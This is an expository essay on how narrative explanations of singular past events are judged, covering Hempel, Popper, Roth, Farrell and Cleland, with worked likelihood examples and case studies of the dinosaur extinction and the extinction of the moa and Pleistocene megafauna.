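# Narrative reasoning about events that happen only once: where it is sound and where it fails

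## What a narrative explanation claims and how it can be tested

A narrative explanation accounts for one particular outcome by setting out, in order, the causes that led to it. Historians explain wars and revolutions this way, and palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists do the same when they ask why a group of animals died out or how a trait arose. They are explaining a singular event, which is one particular event or process rather than a kind of event that recurs. They cannot rerun it to see whether the outcome would be the same, so they rely on traces, the present effects of a past event, such as fossils, documents or log files. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1940s over whether a story based on traces explains anything and, if it does, how to tell a sound story from a merely persuasive one.

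A narrative explanation claims more than a chronicle, which lists events by date. Suppose a village stood empty by 1360, and the surviving records mention a flood in 1342 and plague in 1349. A historian could verify every entry in this chronicle without knowing why the villagers left. Suppose the historian adds that the flood ruined the fields, that some tenants then gave up their holdings, and that the rest followed because too few neighbours remained to share the ploughing. These causal claims can be false even if every date is right, and a second historian could blame the plague from the same chronicle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History*, to explain an outcome is to find what produced it or what raised its chances. Usually the same events did both, but not always, and some of the difficulties below arise when they didn't.

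### Hempel's demand for laws

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1942 article "The Function of General Laws in History". Hempel held that every scientific explanation deduces the event from statements of particular conditions and general laws. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. His example was a car radiator that cracked overnight. The conditions are that the radiator was full of water, its lid was tight and the temperature fell below freezing. The laws describe how water freezes and how its pressure then rises.

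Historians rarely write like that, as Hempel knew. He replied that they leave their laws unstated, so most of what they offer is an "explanation sketch", an outline with gaps where the laws should go. On his account, the remark that farmers left a region because of drought relies on some generalisation about people moving to places with better living conditions, and the story of a revolution relies on one about how much discontent a population will bear.

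But nobody has found laws of this kind that hold. The essay *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) looks for them at the level of individuals, groups, organisations and whole wars or revolutions, and finds only generalisations with exceptions. For example, people follow charismatic leaders, but only some people and only some of the time. No one could deduce a particular revolution from such statements. The essay recommends looking for causal mechanisms instead, as the social scientists Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly did in *Dynamics of Contention*. They found competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, without assuming that the two had to follow the same course. A mechanism can support a single link in a narrative without determining how the story ends.

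In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel allowed explanations to use laws that are only statistical. If an urn holds 999 white balls and one black, the proportion explains why a particular draw produced a white one. He still required the probability to be fairly close to 1, though he thought it arbitrary to set a minimum such as 0.8. This condition is hard to meet in history, because many of the outcomes that people most want explained looked improbable beforehand. By Hempel's standard, an improbable outcome has no explanation, however well we know what led up to it.

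The same essay distinguishes two kinds of "why" question. One assumes that something happened and asks what caused it. The other asks what reasons there are to believe that it happened or will happen. Hempel thought that any adequate answer to the first question could also answer the second. On his view, anyone who can explain an event could have expected it, given the same information beforehand. If he was right, explaining the past and forecasting the future are essentially the same skill. Much of the later literature on narrative in effect denies this.

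### Popper on processes that run once

Karl Popper agreed with Hempel that explaining a single event requires both particular facts and a general law. To explain why a thread broke, for example, we need the facts that it could carry one pound and that someone hung two pounds on it, along with a law about threads. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked a different idea, that history as a whole has laws of development.

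Popper argued that a law applies to every process of a certain kind, so testing it requires new instances. The evolution of life on earth is a single process, and so is the development of human society. Someone who can observe only one such process has no other instance on which to test a supposed law, and a description of that process, however accurate, is still a statement about something that happened once. He compared this observer to someone who watches a single caterpillar with great care and cannot foresee that it will become a butterfly.

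A population's growth over three centuries is a fact about a particular place and period, and it doesn't guarantee growth over the next decade. A trend lasts as long as the conditions that sustain it, so anyone who projects it forward should identify those conditions and give some reason to think they will persist. People who treat a trend as a law skip this step, often without noticing.

Popper thought that singular processes can be understood causally. When the wind shakes a tree and an apple falls, known laws govern the pressure of the wind, the snapping of the stalk and the fall, although no single law covers the whole sequence. A process that happened only once can consist of steps of kinds that have occurred thousands of times, and those other cases can support a narrative about it. Farnam Street, a site for general readers, similarly concludes from Popper that knowledge of human tendencies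 and physical laws can justify expecting one thing to make another somewhat likely, though without the regularity of a solar system.

In the 1957 preface, Popper adds a separate argument against prediction. The growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says this argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will follow under stated conditions.

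### Danto and Roth on explanations that need a story

In the 1960s, Arthur Danto responded to Hempel's view that historical explanation needs laws by examining what historians explain. He used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes one event by reference to a later one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true of 1618, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. Later events can therefore add to what is true of an earlier year.

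Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, builds a theory on this. He asks whether someone could recast an explanatory story in another form without losing anything. Hempel's radiator explanation can easily be restated as facts and laws, so its story form is inessential. Roth's main example of an explanation that can't be recast this way is Raul Hilberg's history of the destruction of the European Jews, which traces the process back to the first German civil-service definition of "non-Aryan" in 1933. Roth restates the conclusion as a narrative sentence: the Holocaust began in 1933. No general law connects that ordinance to the camps, and Hilberg supports the connection by laying out the sequence of memoranda, offices and routines that led from one to the other. Roth concludes that only a narrative can explain such cases.

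Roth adds a more contentious claim, that events of this sort exist only under a historian's description. He accepts that the killings took place, but thinks it depends on the narrative which occurrences, at which sites and dates, make up one event with one beginning. He concludes that two narratives of the same years need not add up to a single account, and that scholars must assess narratives case by case, largely by comparing each with its rivals.

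The observation about narrative sentences seems right, and it weakens Hempel's parallel between explaining and predicting, because some of what historians explain could not have been stated in advance. Roth's argument does less to help a reader choose between narratives. Whether a 1933 ordinance set officials on the path that Hilberg describes is a causal question, and a historian could answer it wrongly even in a well-constructed narrative.

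Hindsight also separates history from forecasting. Louis Mink held that stories come only afterwards, because a battle can be called decisive, or an idea seminal, only in retrospect. Alasdair MacIntyre answered that people live their lives as stories before anyone tells them. In *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), Van den Akker sides with Mink, arguing that people cannot understand what they are doing in terms of consequences that have not yet occurred. People who write scenarios about the future write as if this were possible. When they call some event next year "the turning point", they make a historian's judgment before the later events that could justify it have happened.

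### Farrell's three questions

The philosopher Margaret Farrell returns to the causal question in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are* (2024). She rejects the view that a narrative explains because it binds many events into one coherent whole. Kim Sterelny, for example, suggests that a consistent account of something as complicated as human evolution is so hard to produce that producing one should count for something. Farrell agrees that it is hard, but she points out that a proposed narrative is a hypothesis, and scientists would not even consider a hypothesis that contradicted itself. Coherence is therefore necessary, but it gives no reason to believe the story. The deserted village supports her point, because the flood and plague accounts are both coherent and yet cannot both give the main reason people left.

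Her own account relies on the idea of a stable causal relationship, one that holds across a wide range of background conditions. She argues that narrative explanations arise when someone wants to explain a single event whose link to the first relevant cause is unstable. Her example is the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's hypothesis about human cognition, which begins with the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos and ends with the human capacities for language, cooperation and reading other minds. That link is unstable because the same ancestor also gave rise to chimpanzees and bonobos. Hrdy therefore proposes intermediate steps. Some ecological change favoured cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the mother help to raise the young. Shared care allowed a longer childhood, which allowed larger brains, and selection then worked on what those brains could do.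 Other researchers accept cooperative breeding as part of the history but think that other factors mattered as much or more.

Three questions follow for any narrative:

- Does each added event make the outcome more probable, given the events already in the story?
- Did the events occur?
- Did they cause one another in the way that the story claims?

The last two need different evidence. Hrdy draws on studies of living monkeys to argue that cooperative breeding makes animals more tolerant of sharing food. Those studies support a general causal link, but she needs evidence about the human lineage to show that our ancestors ever bred cooperatively. A narrative can therefore have well-supported links and no support for its events, which is one reason careful scientists sometimes look as if they were making things up. In the village example, by contrast, the records establish the events but not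 the links. Whether a link holds is partly a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if some condition had been different.

Farrell's first question sets a weaker standard than Hempel's. A story that raises the probability of an outcome from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 fails Hempel's requirement of high probability but still makes progress by Farrell's standard. Her standard is a rule of thumb, however, as she partly concedes when she writes that added events often, but not always, raise the probability. In a stock counterexample from the philosophy of causation, a golfer's badly hit ball strikes a branch and bounces into the hole. The collision made a hole-in-one less probable at that moment, but any true account of the shot must include it. In a case like this, the causal question has to take precedence over the probabilistic one.

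Some of the connections in a scientific narrative may not be causal. Álvarez Arias (2026), in *Non-causal Connections in Scientific Narratives*, argues from a case in sedimentology that researchers also link scattered observations by kinship, treating them as phases of one changing phenomenon before anyone has explained the change. This seems compatible with Farrell's account if kinship determines what the narrative is about and causes explain the change. Farrell presented her account again in a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, *Causal Properties of Narrative Explanations* (2026), where she described her standards for judging narratives as largely those of other sciences.

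### What a single trace can show

If the standards are the ordinary ones, the ordinary tools for weighing evidence should apply. One is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965. It holds that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Statisticians use "likelihood" for the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, while Farrell uses it for the probability of the outcome given the story.

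Suppose an archivist finds a rent roll from 1345 that lists half of the village's holdings as vacant. If the flood of 1342 emptied the village, we would expect such a roll, with a probability of, say, 0.8. If the plague of 1349 emptied it, so many vacancies four years earlier would be surprising, though a bad landlord might explain them, and the probability might be 0.1. The roll therefore favours the flood over the plague by a factor of eight.

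That does not make the flood eight times as probable as the plague. Suppose that among similar deserted villages in the region, the plague emptied nine for every one that a flood emptied. Those villages are the reference class, the set of past cases that a historian treats as similar, and they put the starting odds at 9 to 1 for the plague. Multiplying the flood's side by eight gives 9 to 8, still slightly in the plague's favour. Suppose an excavation then finds no pottery from after 1345, which has a probability of 0.6 under the flood and 0.06 under the plague. If the two traces are independent under each hypothesis, the odds become 80 to 9 for the flood, a probability of about 90 per cent.

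A smoking gun is a trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do. Historians can often hope to find one because a past event tends to leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer it, which philosophers call the asymmetry of overdetermination. When every available trace is about equally probable under two hypotheses, the evidence does not decide between them, and the result is underdetermination. The calculation above also compares only the hypotheses included in it, so if raiders in fact drove the villagers out in 1344, it will still strongly favor the flood.

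### The two probabilities of a detailed story

Adding detail helps a story on Farrell's first question but hurts it on her second, because every added event is one more thing that may not have happened. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given that all the earlier steps occurred. The probability that all five occur is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Suppose also that the outcome has a probability of 0.9 if all five steps occur and 0.1 if any of them fails.

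| Steps in the story | Probability that all of them occur | Probability of the outcome if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

A reader who follows the story step by step judges the outcome by the figures in the last column, so it comes to seem almost inevitable, even though the chance that the story is true has dropped to one in three. Before anyone knows whether any step has occurred, the probability of the outcome is 0.36, however much of the story someone tells.

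Multiplying like this is legitimate only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. A step that would be rare on its own may be quite probable once the previous one has happened, so multiplying the stand-alone figures will make the story look far less probable than it is. An outcome can also be probable when the story leading to it is not. If the outcome had a probability of 0.7 even when some step failed, its overall probability would be about 0.77, with the story still at 0.33. Such an outcome comes from a robust process, one that would have led to much the same result through many different sequences of events, so refuting one sequence proves very little.

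A detailed story about a past event can often still be credible, because the outcome is already known and counts as evidence. In the table's example, learning that the outcome occurred raises the probability of the five-step story from 0.33 to 0.81, because the outcome is nine times as probable if the story is true as if it is false. With the robust process, the probability rises only to 0.39, because the outcome would probably have occurred anyway. Traces can then support the individual steps. If they raise the probability of each step from 0.8 to 0.98, the probability of the whole chain is about 0.90, even before the known outcome is taken into account. Some philosophers also defend telling a speculative narrative early, so that researchers know which traces to look for.

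None of this helps with a story about the future. The outcome is unknown, the steps have left no traces, and the figure of 0.8 is itself somebody's judgement. Small errors in that figure compound, so five steps at 0.7 give 0.17, while five at 0.9 give 0.59. Readers will find it hard to correct for this, since experiments on the conjunction fallacy have found that people often rate a detailed description as more probable than a plainer one that it contains. These problems ease only as time passes. Once the first two steps have happened, the rest of the story has a probability of 0.51, and so does the outcome. If the second step fails instead, the story has failed, and the outcome can happen only by another route, which has a probability of 0.1 in this example.

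## The extinction of the dinosaurs

About 66 million years ago every dinosaur except the birds died out, along with the flying reptiles, the ammonites and most of the plankton that build chalky shells. Palaeontologists estimate that 75 to 85 per cent of all species disappeared. Most earth scientists now attribute the extinctions to an asteroid about 10 kilometres across that struck what is now the coast of Mexico. By the late 1980s most geologists had accepted that a huge object had hit the earth. Persuading palaeontologists that the impact caused the extinctions took further work, and researchers still argue over how much volcanic eruptions in India contributed.

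### Many suspects before 1980

Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered an epidemic, climate change, volcanism, a meteorite impact, a nearby supernova (an exploding star) and "evolutionary senescence", the idea that a lineage grows old and dies as an individual does. Others proposed a reversal of the earth's magnetic field, or a flood of fresh water from an arctic lake. Almost all the evidence came from fossils. Each hypothesis was meant to explain the dinosaurs' disappearance, so the disappearance itself gave little reason to prefer any of them, a problem known as underdetermination. The philosopher Carol Cleland reports in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011) that most palaeontologists suspected they would never know the answer. A measurement that two scientists had planned for another purpose ended the underdetermination.

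### Iridium in the boundary clay

Near Gubbio in Italy, a layer of clay one centimetre thick separates limestone full of Cretaceous plankton from limestone in which nearly all those species are missing. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium. This metal is rare in the earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed, but meteoritic dust adds a little at a steady rate. The amount in the clay should therefore show how long the layer took to form.

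*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980) reports measurements of 28 elements in the Italian rocks. Iridium rose about thirtyfold at the boundary, from 0.3 to 9.1 parts per billion, while none of the other 27 elements doubled relative to its usual pattern. Iridium rose about 160-fold at Stevns Klint, a sea cliff south of Copenhagen, and about twentyfold at Woodside Creek in New Zealand.

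They then looked for an ordinary source. Two clay layers from just below the boundary contained no detectable iridium, so clay did not collect it by itself. The sea over the Danish site could have held only about a twentieth of the iridium in the clay. Ordinary crustal rock would have raised the levels of the other elements too. Currents could have swept away the clay and left the meteoritic dust, but only if they ran at exactly the right speed in both Italy and Denmark, at the time of the extinctions and at no other time the group had sampled. The group thought this too contrived but could not rule it out.

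A supernova could have supplied the iridium. The group estimated the chance of one close enough in the past 100 million years at about one in a billion, but tested the idea anyway. A supernova should also produce about one atom of plutonium-244 for every thousand of iridium, and roughly half of the plutonium would remain after 65 million years. They found none, although their method could have detected a tenth of the expected amount. Seawater chemistry might have removed the plutonium, so they also compared iridium's two stable isotopes. Their ratio can differ by up to a factor of two between supernovae, but in the clay it matched ordinary solar-system iridium to within about 1.5 per cent. A supernova would make the iridium probable but both of these results improbable, so the group rejected that explanation.

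That left a source within the solar system. To estimate its size, they multiplied the iridium under each square centimetre at Gubbio (8 billionths of a gram) by the surface area of the earth, and divided by the proportion of iridium in a typical kind of meteorite (half a part per million). They assumed that 22 per cent of the debris had spread around the world, a fraction borrowed from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. This gave a body of roughly 340 billion tonnes, 6.6 kilometres across. They admitted that the Krakatoa figure was weak, but diameter varies with the cube root of mass, so even a tenfold error would change the diameter by little more than a factor of two. The Danish clay, which was richer in iridium, gave 14 kilometres. After considering other estimates, including one from the rate at which asteroids hit the earth, they settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

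They also proposed that the impact caused the extinction by putting dust into the upper atmosphere. The dust would have blocked sunlight for several years and stopped photosynthesis, and the food chains that depended on it would have collapsed.

An impact gave scientists reason to expect iridium all over the world and an epidemic did not, although this evidence did not rule out disease. Cleland points out that scientists stopped discussing the disease hypothesis without ever declaring it refuted. Volcanism was harder to dismiss. Volcanoes bring up material from the mantle, which holds more iridium than the crust, and at about the right time eruptions had covered at least a million square kilometres of India with the lavas known as the Deccan Traps. The iridium therefore favoured both impact and volcanism over the other explanations, but it was much less useful for choosing between the two.

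### Shocked quartz and the crater

In 1984 the geologist Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that quartz grains from the boundary had crossing sets of parallel fractures. Only enormous pressure produces this "shocked quartz", and geologists then knew of it only at meteor craters and nuclear explosion sites. Fieldwork did not support the suggestion that violent eruptions could also produce it, and later studies undercut the claim that volcanoes could spread iridium worldwide. Shocked quartz was therefore probable given an impact but very improbable given volcanism, and most geologists accepted the impact before anyone had shown where it happened.

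According to the 1980 paper, an asteroid of the estimated size should have left a crater about 200 kilometres wide, but none of the three craters then known to be more than 100 kilometres across seemed to fit. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried structure of about the right size at Chicxulub, on the northern edge of the Yucatán peninsula, where oil geologists had noticed it years earlier. Argon dating, which relies on the radioactive decay of potassium, dated its melted rock to the same age as the boundary. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues refined the match using glass from the impact and volcanic ash from Montana, and found that the impact and the boundary fell within about 32,000 years of each other. Older works, including the 1980 paper, date both to 65 million years ago because they used an earlier calibration.

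Cleland argues that the crater was not the decisive discovery, though popular accounts sometimes treat it as one. A single crater in Mexico is hard to connect with a worldwide extinction, whereas the iridium and quartz occur in boundary sediments around the world. If no one had found a crater, few geologists would have changed their minds, because there was about a two-thirds chance that the asteroid had fallen in the ocean, where the sea floor eventually sinks into the mantle along with its craters.

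Finding a crater of the right size and age is much stronger evidence for the impact than failing to find one would have been against it. Suppose, for illustration, that geologists had a 1 in 4 chance of finding such a crater if the impact occurred, and a 1 in 100 chance of finding one by coincidence if it did not. Finding the crater then favours the impact by a factor of 25, whereas failing to find it would have counted against the impact by a factor of only 1.3.

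### Cleland's method and the asymmetry of overdetermination

This case is the main example in the account of historical science that Cleland set out in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002). An experimenter tests a generalisation by repeating a condition and varying everything else, but a geologist cannot repeat an asteroid impact. In Cleland's account, historical researchers start with puzzling traces and propose several hypotheses, each of which gives the traces a common cause. They then search for a smoking gun among traces that nobody has yet found.

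A smoking gun favors a hypothesis only over the rivals under discussion at the time. Iridium favored impact and volcanism over disease, but researchers needed shocked quartz to decide between impact and volcanism. If someone later proposes a new rival, or discovers that another process can produce the same trace, researchers have to look for new evidence.

Cleland expects such a trace to be found because of the asymmetry of overdetermination, a principle she takes from the philosopher David Lewis. When a baseball breaks a window, pieces of glass scatter across the room, and a few of them are enough for someone to infer what happened. Erasing the traces of a burglary is much harder than preventing it, because the burglar has to remove footprints, fingerprints and flakes of skin separately. By contrast, a few present conditions seldom settle what comes later. A short circuit may start a fire,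 but only if there is something to burn and no sprinkler puts it out.

The asteroid left iridium, shocked quartz, tiny glass beads, soot and ash. Cleland argues that scientists would have had excellent grounds for inferring an impact even if the clay had contained no iridium. She allows that the asymmetry may be a matter of probability, with a few traces making the event very likely rather than certain. The asymmetry also concerns all the traces that exist, and scientists may not be able to find them all, because traces decay and some can be detected only with instruments that nobody has built yet.

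The asymmetry is more useful for determining whether the asteroid struck than whether it killed the dinosaurs. An impact happens in one place and leaves traces over a wide area. The claim that it caused the extinctions also implies something about how the animals would have fared without it, which a layer of clay cannot record.

### Turner on prediction

Cleland also holds that prediction plays little part in accepting or rejecting such hypotheses. The Alvarezes found the iridium while investigating a different question. She argues that even now nobody could deduce an iridium layer from an impact, because some meteorites contain little iridium and geological processes might have dispersed it.

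Derek Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, replies that this notion of prediction is too strict. He proposes a looser one based on the law of likelihood, in which a hypothesis predicts a trace, relative to a rival, whenever the trace would favour it over that rival. In this sense, the impact hypothesis predicts iridium and the pandemic hypothesis does not. He also thinks Cleland shifts between saying that nobody can predict the iridium and that the prediction carries little risk, since geological processes may have destroyed the signal.

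Cleland and Turner disagree most usefully over the palaeontologist Peter Ward's search for ammonites, shelled relatives of squid. If the impact killed them, their fossils should continue right up to the boundary. In northern Spain, Ward found none within 10 metres of it and concluded that ammonites had died out thousands of years too early for the impact to have killed them. He then moved a short way up the coast into France, where he found plenty right up to the boundary. Cleland argues that Ward's expectation was too vague to count as a test, since it was only that such fossils probably existed somewhere, and that they would have mattered just as much if he had found them by chance. Turner answers that a vague prediction still counts as evidence when it comes true, especially since nobody could have tailored the impact hypothesis to fossils that Ward had yet to find.

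The success in France should count for more than the failure in Spain. Ammonites can vanish from one stretch of coast and thrive on another, so their absence in Spain was fairly probable whether or not the whole group had already died out. Abundant ammonites just below the boundary in France would have been nearly impossible if the group had died out thousands of years earlier.

The 1980 paper contains an even better example for Turner. In the San Juan Basin of New Mexico, the rocks' magnetism seemed to show that the last dinosaurs had outlived the plankton. A single sudden catastrophe could hardly explain that, and Alvarez and colleagues predicted that the mismatch would prove to be an error. This was a risky retrodiction, a prediction of what undiscovered evidence about the past will show. In 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues dated some of the last dinosaur-bearing rocks in that basin to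 between about 66.4 and 66.0 million years ago, before the impact.

### Did the impact cause the extinctions?

In the early 1980s many palaeontologists accepted that the impact had happened but doubted that it had killed much. They could not tell from the fossils whether the deaths had taken a few years, 10,000 years or even 500,000, and some groups seemed to have been declining already. The problem is worse for rare animals, because the youngest fossil found is usually older than the last animal that lived.

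Small, abundant fossils gave a sharper picture. Shell-building plankton changed abruptly at the boundary. In North America, pollen from flowering plants continues up to the boundary and then gives way to masses of fern spores. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980. Such a sudden change would be expected after a catastrophe but not during a slow decline. Most palaeontologists came to accept that there had been a catastrophe, although the fossils show when it happened more clearly than what caused it, and the Deccan eruptions were under way at about the same time.

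Two studies in 2019 tried to date the lavas precisely. Blair Schoene and colleagues, using uranium and lead in zircon crystals, found four main pulses, one of which began tens of thousands of years before the impact. Courtney Sprain and colleagues, using argon, found a steadier flow, with about three-quarters of the lava erupting after the boundary. The difference matters because lava that erupted afterwards cannot have started the extinctions.

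The climate effect of a pulse also depends on the time between its eruptions. *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions*, a conference abstract, reports from magnetic data that one section of the Traps erupted roughly every 3,000 years. Volcanic sulphur falls out of the air within a few years, so its cooling could hardly have built up from one eruption to the next. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer, so it could have accumulated.

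Volcanic gas does not always escape at the same time as lava. *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Hull, 2020) combined past temperatures with a carbon cycle model and found that the main release of gas probably began and ended well before the impact. If so, life had largely survived the warming by the time the asteroid arrived.

Researchers use models to estimate what the impact and the eruptions would each have done alone, work that Turner finds missing from Cleland's account. In 2020 Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza and colleagues simulated the climate under each and mapped where dinosaurs could have lived. In the model, a severe impact winter left almost no suitable habitat, while the eruptions left a good deal. These results depend on how much sunlight they assumed the impact blocked, and on how well habitats inferred from fossils reflect the conditions dinosaurs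 could tolerate.

### Working backwards from the sediments

Cox and Keller (2023), in *A Bayesian inversion for emissions and export productivity across the end-Cretaceous boundary*, did not choose a cause at the start. They took a standard model of how carbon moves between air, ocean and sediment, gave it a trial history of gas emissions and ocean productivity from 67 to 65 million years ago, and compared the output with the geological record. The computer then adjusted the history and repeated the comparison, favouring changes that improved the fit. Dartmouth's *Study Removes Human Bias From Debate Over Dinosaurs’ Demise* (2023) reports more than 300,000 scenarios.

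The best-fitting histories had two drops in the amount of organic carbon sinking into the deep ocean, and no clear burst of carbon dioxide or sulphur dioxide at the boundary. Total emissions were consistent with what geologists expect from the Deccan Traps. Dartmouth reports that the volcanic gases alone could have triggered the extinction.

That goes well beyond the calculation. The model estimates gases and ocean productivity but does not include dinosaurs, so it cannot show how much climate change it would have taken to kill them. One of the two drops in sinking carbon came at about the time of the impact, and Dartmouth's account attributes that drop to the asteroid. People still chose the model, the records and the starting assumptions, so the claim to have removed human bias is too strong.

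Cox (2024) concludes more narrowly in his thesis, *A Bayesian Inversion for Emissions and Export Productivity Across the End-Cretaceous Boundary*, that if the impact killed the dinosaurs, its carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide were not the direct cause. Even this may be too firm, because a reconstruction covering two million years could easily miss a few years of sulphur haze. The method is better suited to slow volcanic change than to a brief catastrophe. It also provides little evidence about darkness from dust, the mechanism that the Alvarez group proposed in 1980. Cem Berk Senel and colleagues revived that idea in 2023 with simulations in which fine rock dust shut down photosynthesis for almost two years.

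### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

Some statistical studies of fossils have suggested that dinosaurs were losing species for millions of years before the impact, but the apparent decline may reflect how hard the later fossils are to find. In 2025 Christopher Dean and colleagues analysed about 8,000 North American fossils from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous, covering four groups that included the tyrannosaurs and the horned dinosaurs. They estimated separately how much land each group occupied and how likely anyone was to find its remains. The occupied area stayed roughly stable, while the chance of finding fossils fell towards the end, partly because less rock of that age is exposed.

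In their New Mexico study, Flynn's group also found that the dinosaurs there differed markedly from those living farther north at about the same time, so a count based mainly on the famous northern sites would miss some of the variety. Both studies make a long decline less plausible for North America, but neither can settle the question for other continents, where well-dated fossils from the last few hundred thousand years before the extinction are scarce.

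Even if dinosaurs were already declining, the asteroid impact could still have killed them off, but it would explain less. If they were flourishing until the end, they would probably have survived for a long time without the impact, so it explains why they were absent from the later world as well as when they disappeared.

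## The moa and the mammoth

Moa were flightless birds, the tallest about three metres high, that browsed and grazed in the forests of New Zealand. They went extinct within a few centuries of the arrival of Polynesian settlers. Most of the largest land mammals outside Africa had died out long before that, late in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. They included the mammoths of the northern steppe, the giant ground sloths of the Americas and Australia's diprotodon, a relative of the wombat about as big as a rhinoceros.

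According to the overkill hypothesis, people exterminated these mammals much as they exterminated the moa. In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2019) claims to know that people were mainly responsible for the moa's extinction, but he suspects that overkill is false as a general explanation of the Pleistocene extinctions.

### The last moa

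Radiocarbon dates give a short and fairly clear timeline for the moa's extinction. According to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014), eggshells show that people began hunting and eating moa on the South Island after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. The birds had disappeared from the island's lowlands by the end of that century, and the last of them had probably died by 1425.

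The settlers might only have finished off birds that were already dying out. Science News' *Giant moa thrived before people reached New Zealand* describes earlier genetic work that suggested this, with disease and volcanic eruptions as possible causes. Palaeontologists also worry that the dinosaurs were already dying out, but moa bones are young enough to contain DNA.

*Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (Allentoft, Heller and colleagues, 2014) combined radiocarbon dating with ancient DNA from 281 moa, most of them from the last 4,000 years. When a population shrinks, it loses rare gene variants and the frequencies of the others drift, so a long decline should make later birds differ genetically from earlier ones. Allentoft and colleagues found no such difference and concluded that the populations were large and stable until they suddenly disappeared.

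This is strong evidence against a decline lasting thousands of years, but not against a brief one. The extinction happened too fast to show in the moa's genes, so an epidemic a few decades before the settlers came might not show either. The timing makes such an epidemic an unlikely explanation. Suppose some natural cause killed off the moa at a random time in the last 4,000 years. The chance of this happening within 150 years after people arrived would be about 1 in 27. If people were responsible, we would expect an extinction roughly that soon after they arrived, so the timing alone favours the human explanation by a factor of 20 or more.

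Few people were needed to exterminate the moa. Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimate that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 inhabitants, or about one person per 100 square kilometres, before moa vanished from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. Small losses can wipe out a species if they continue. A population that loses 3 per cent more each year than it replaces will fall to about 1 per cent of its original size in 150 years.

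We can be confident that people killed off the moa even though the details are unsettled. Besides hunting, the settlers burned forests and brought the Polynesian rat, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* models how people spread, quickly across the North Island and probably more slowly across the South, but describes the effect of this pattern on the bird extinctions as poorly understood.

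### Why the mammoth is harder

Currie explains the contrast through what he calls an epistemic situation, which covers the thing under study, including how well it preserves, and the knowledge and techniques of the people studying it. The same narrative can be secure in one situation and insecure in another. The general version of overkill also claims more than the moa version. It holds that people caused all these extinctions, including the moa's, but they could have killed off the moa without killing off the mammoths.

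Most of the Pleistocene animals died out more than 10,000 years ago, so their traces have had far longer to decay than those of moa, which died out about 600 years ago. Preservation conditions in Australia also differ from those in New Zealand, often in ways that make the Australian extinctions hard to date.

The date when people reached Australia is even less certain. Currie reports estimates ranging from 40,000 years ago to tens of thousands of years earlier. The dates for New Zealand differ much less, with Currie putting the settlers' arrival around the twelfth century and the DNA study in the late thirteenth. Suppose people could have reached Australia at any time within a 20,000-year window, and natural causes could have produced the extinctions at any time within 100,000 years. The extinctions would then have a 1 in 5 chance of falling in the window by coincidence. An apparent match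 in timing would favour human causes over natural ones by a factor of at most five, compared with about 27 in New Zealand.

New Zealand was also isolated, so rats could have reached it only with people, and any harm the rats did counts as part of the human impact. In North America, by Currie's account, people were part of a wider invasion that included wolves, which makes the effect of people hard to separate from that of the other invaders.

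The climate was changing too, and this seems to me the most serious difficulty of all for the general hypothesis.

Better dating could narrow the other gaps. But where people arrived just as the climate was shifting, even perfect dates would not separate the effects of the two. Currie adds that archaeologists have learnt to distrust neat stories with a single cause, but this reason is weaker because he accepts the story of the moa, which is just as neat.

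### Evidence on the Pleistocene extinctions

One way around the problem is to look at places that people reached long after the climate changed. Ground sloths disappeared from the American mainland around the end of the last ice age, but in 2005 David Steadman and colleagues showed that they survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years longer, until about the time people arrived. If the changing climate had killed the mainland sloths, it would be surprising that the island ones survived.

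The overall pattern of extinctions also suggests that people were responsible. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that were alive 50,000 years ago, of which 11 survive. They attribute the losses mainly to people. Earlier swings between cold and warm periods had caused no comparable losses.

In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman and colleagues (2023) used genomes to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 surviving species of large animals. This is possible because an animal inherits two copies of most of its DNA, and the two copies tend to share a more recent ancestor when the population is small. Populations had declined in 91 per cent of the species, with the largest species declining most. Declines became widespread on every landmass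 between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the group found this easier to explain by the spread of people than by climate.

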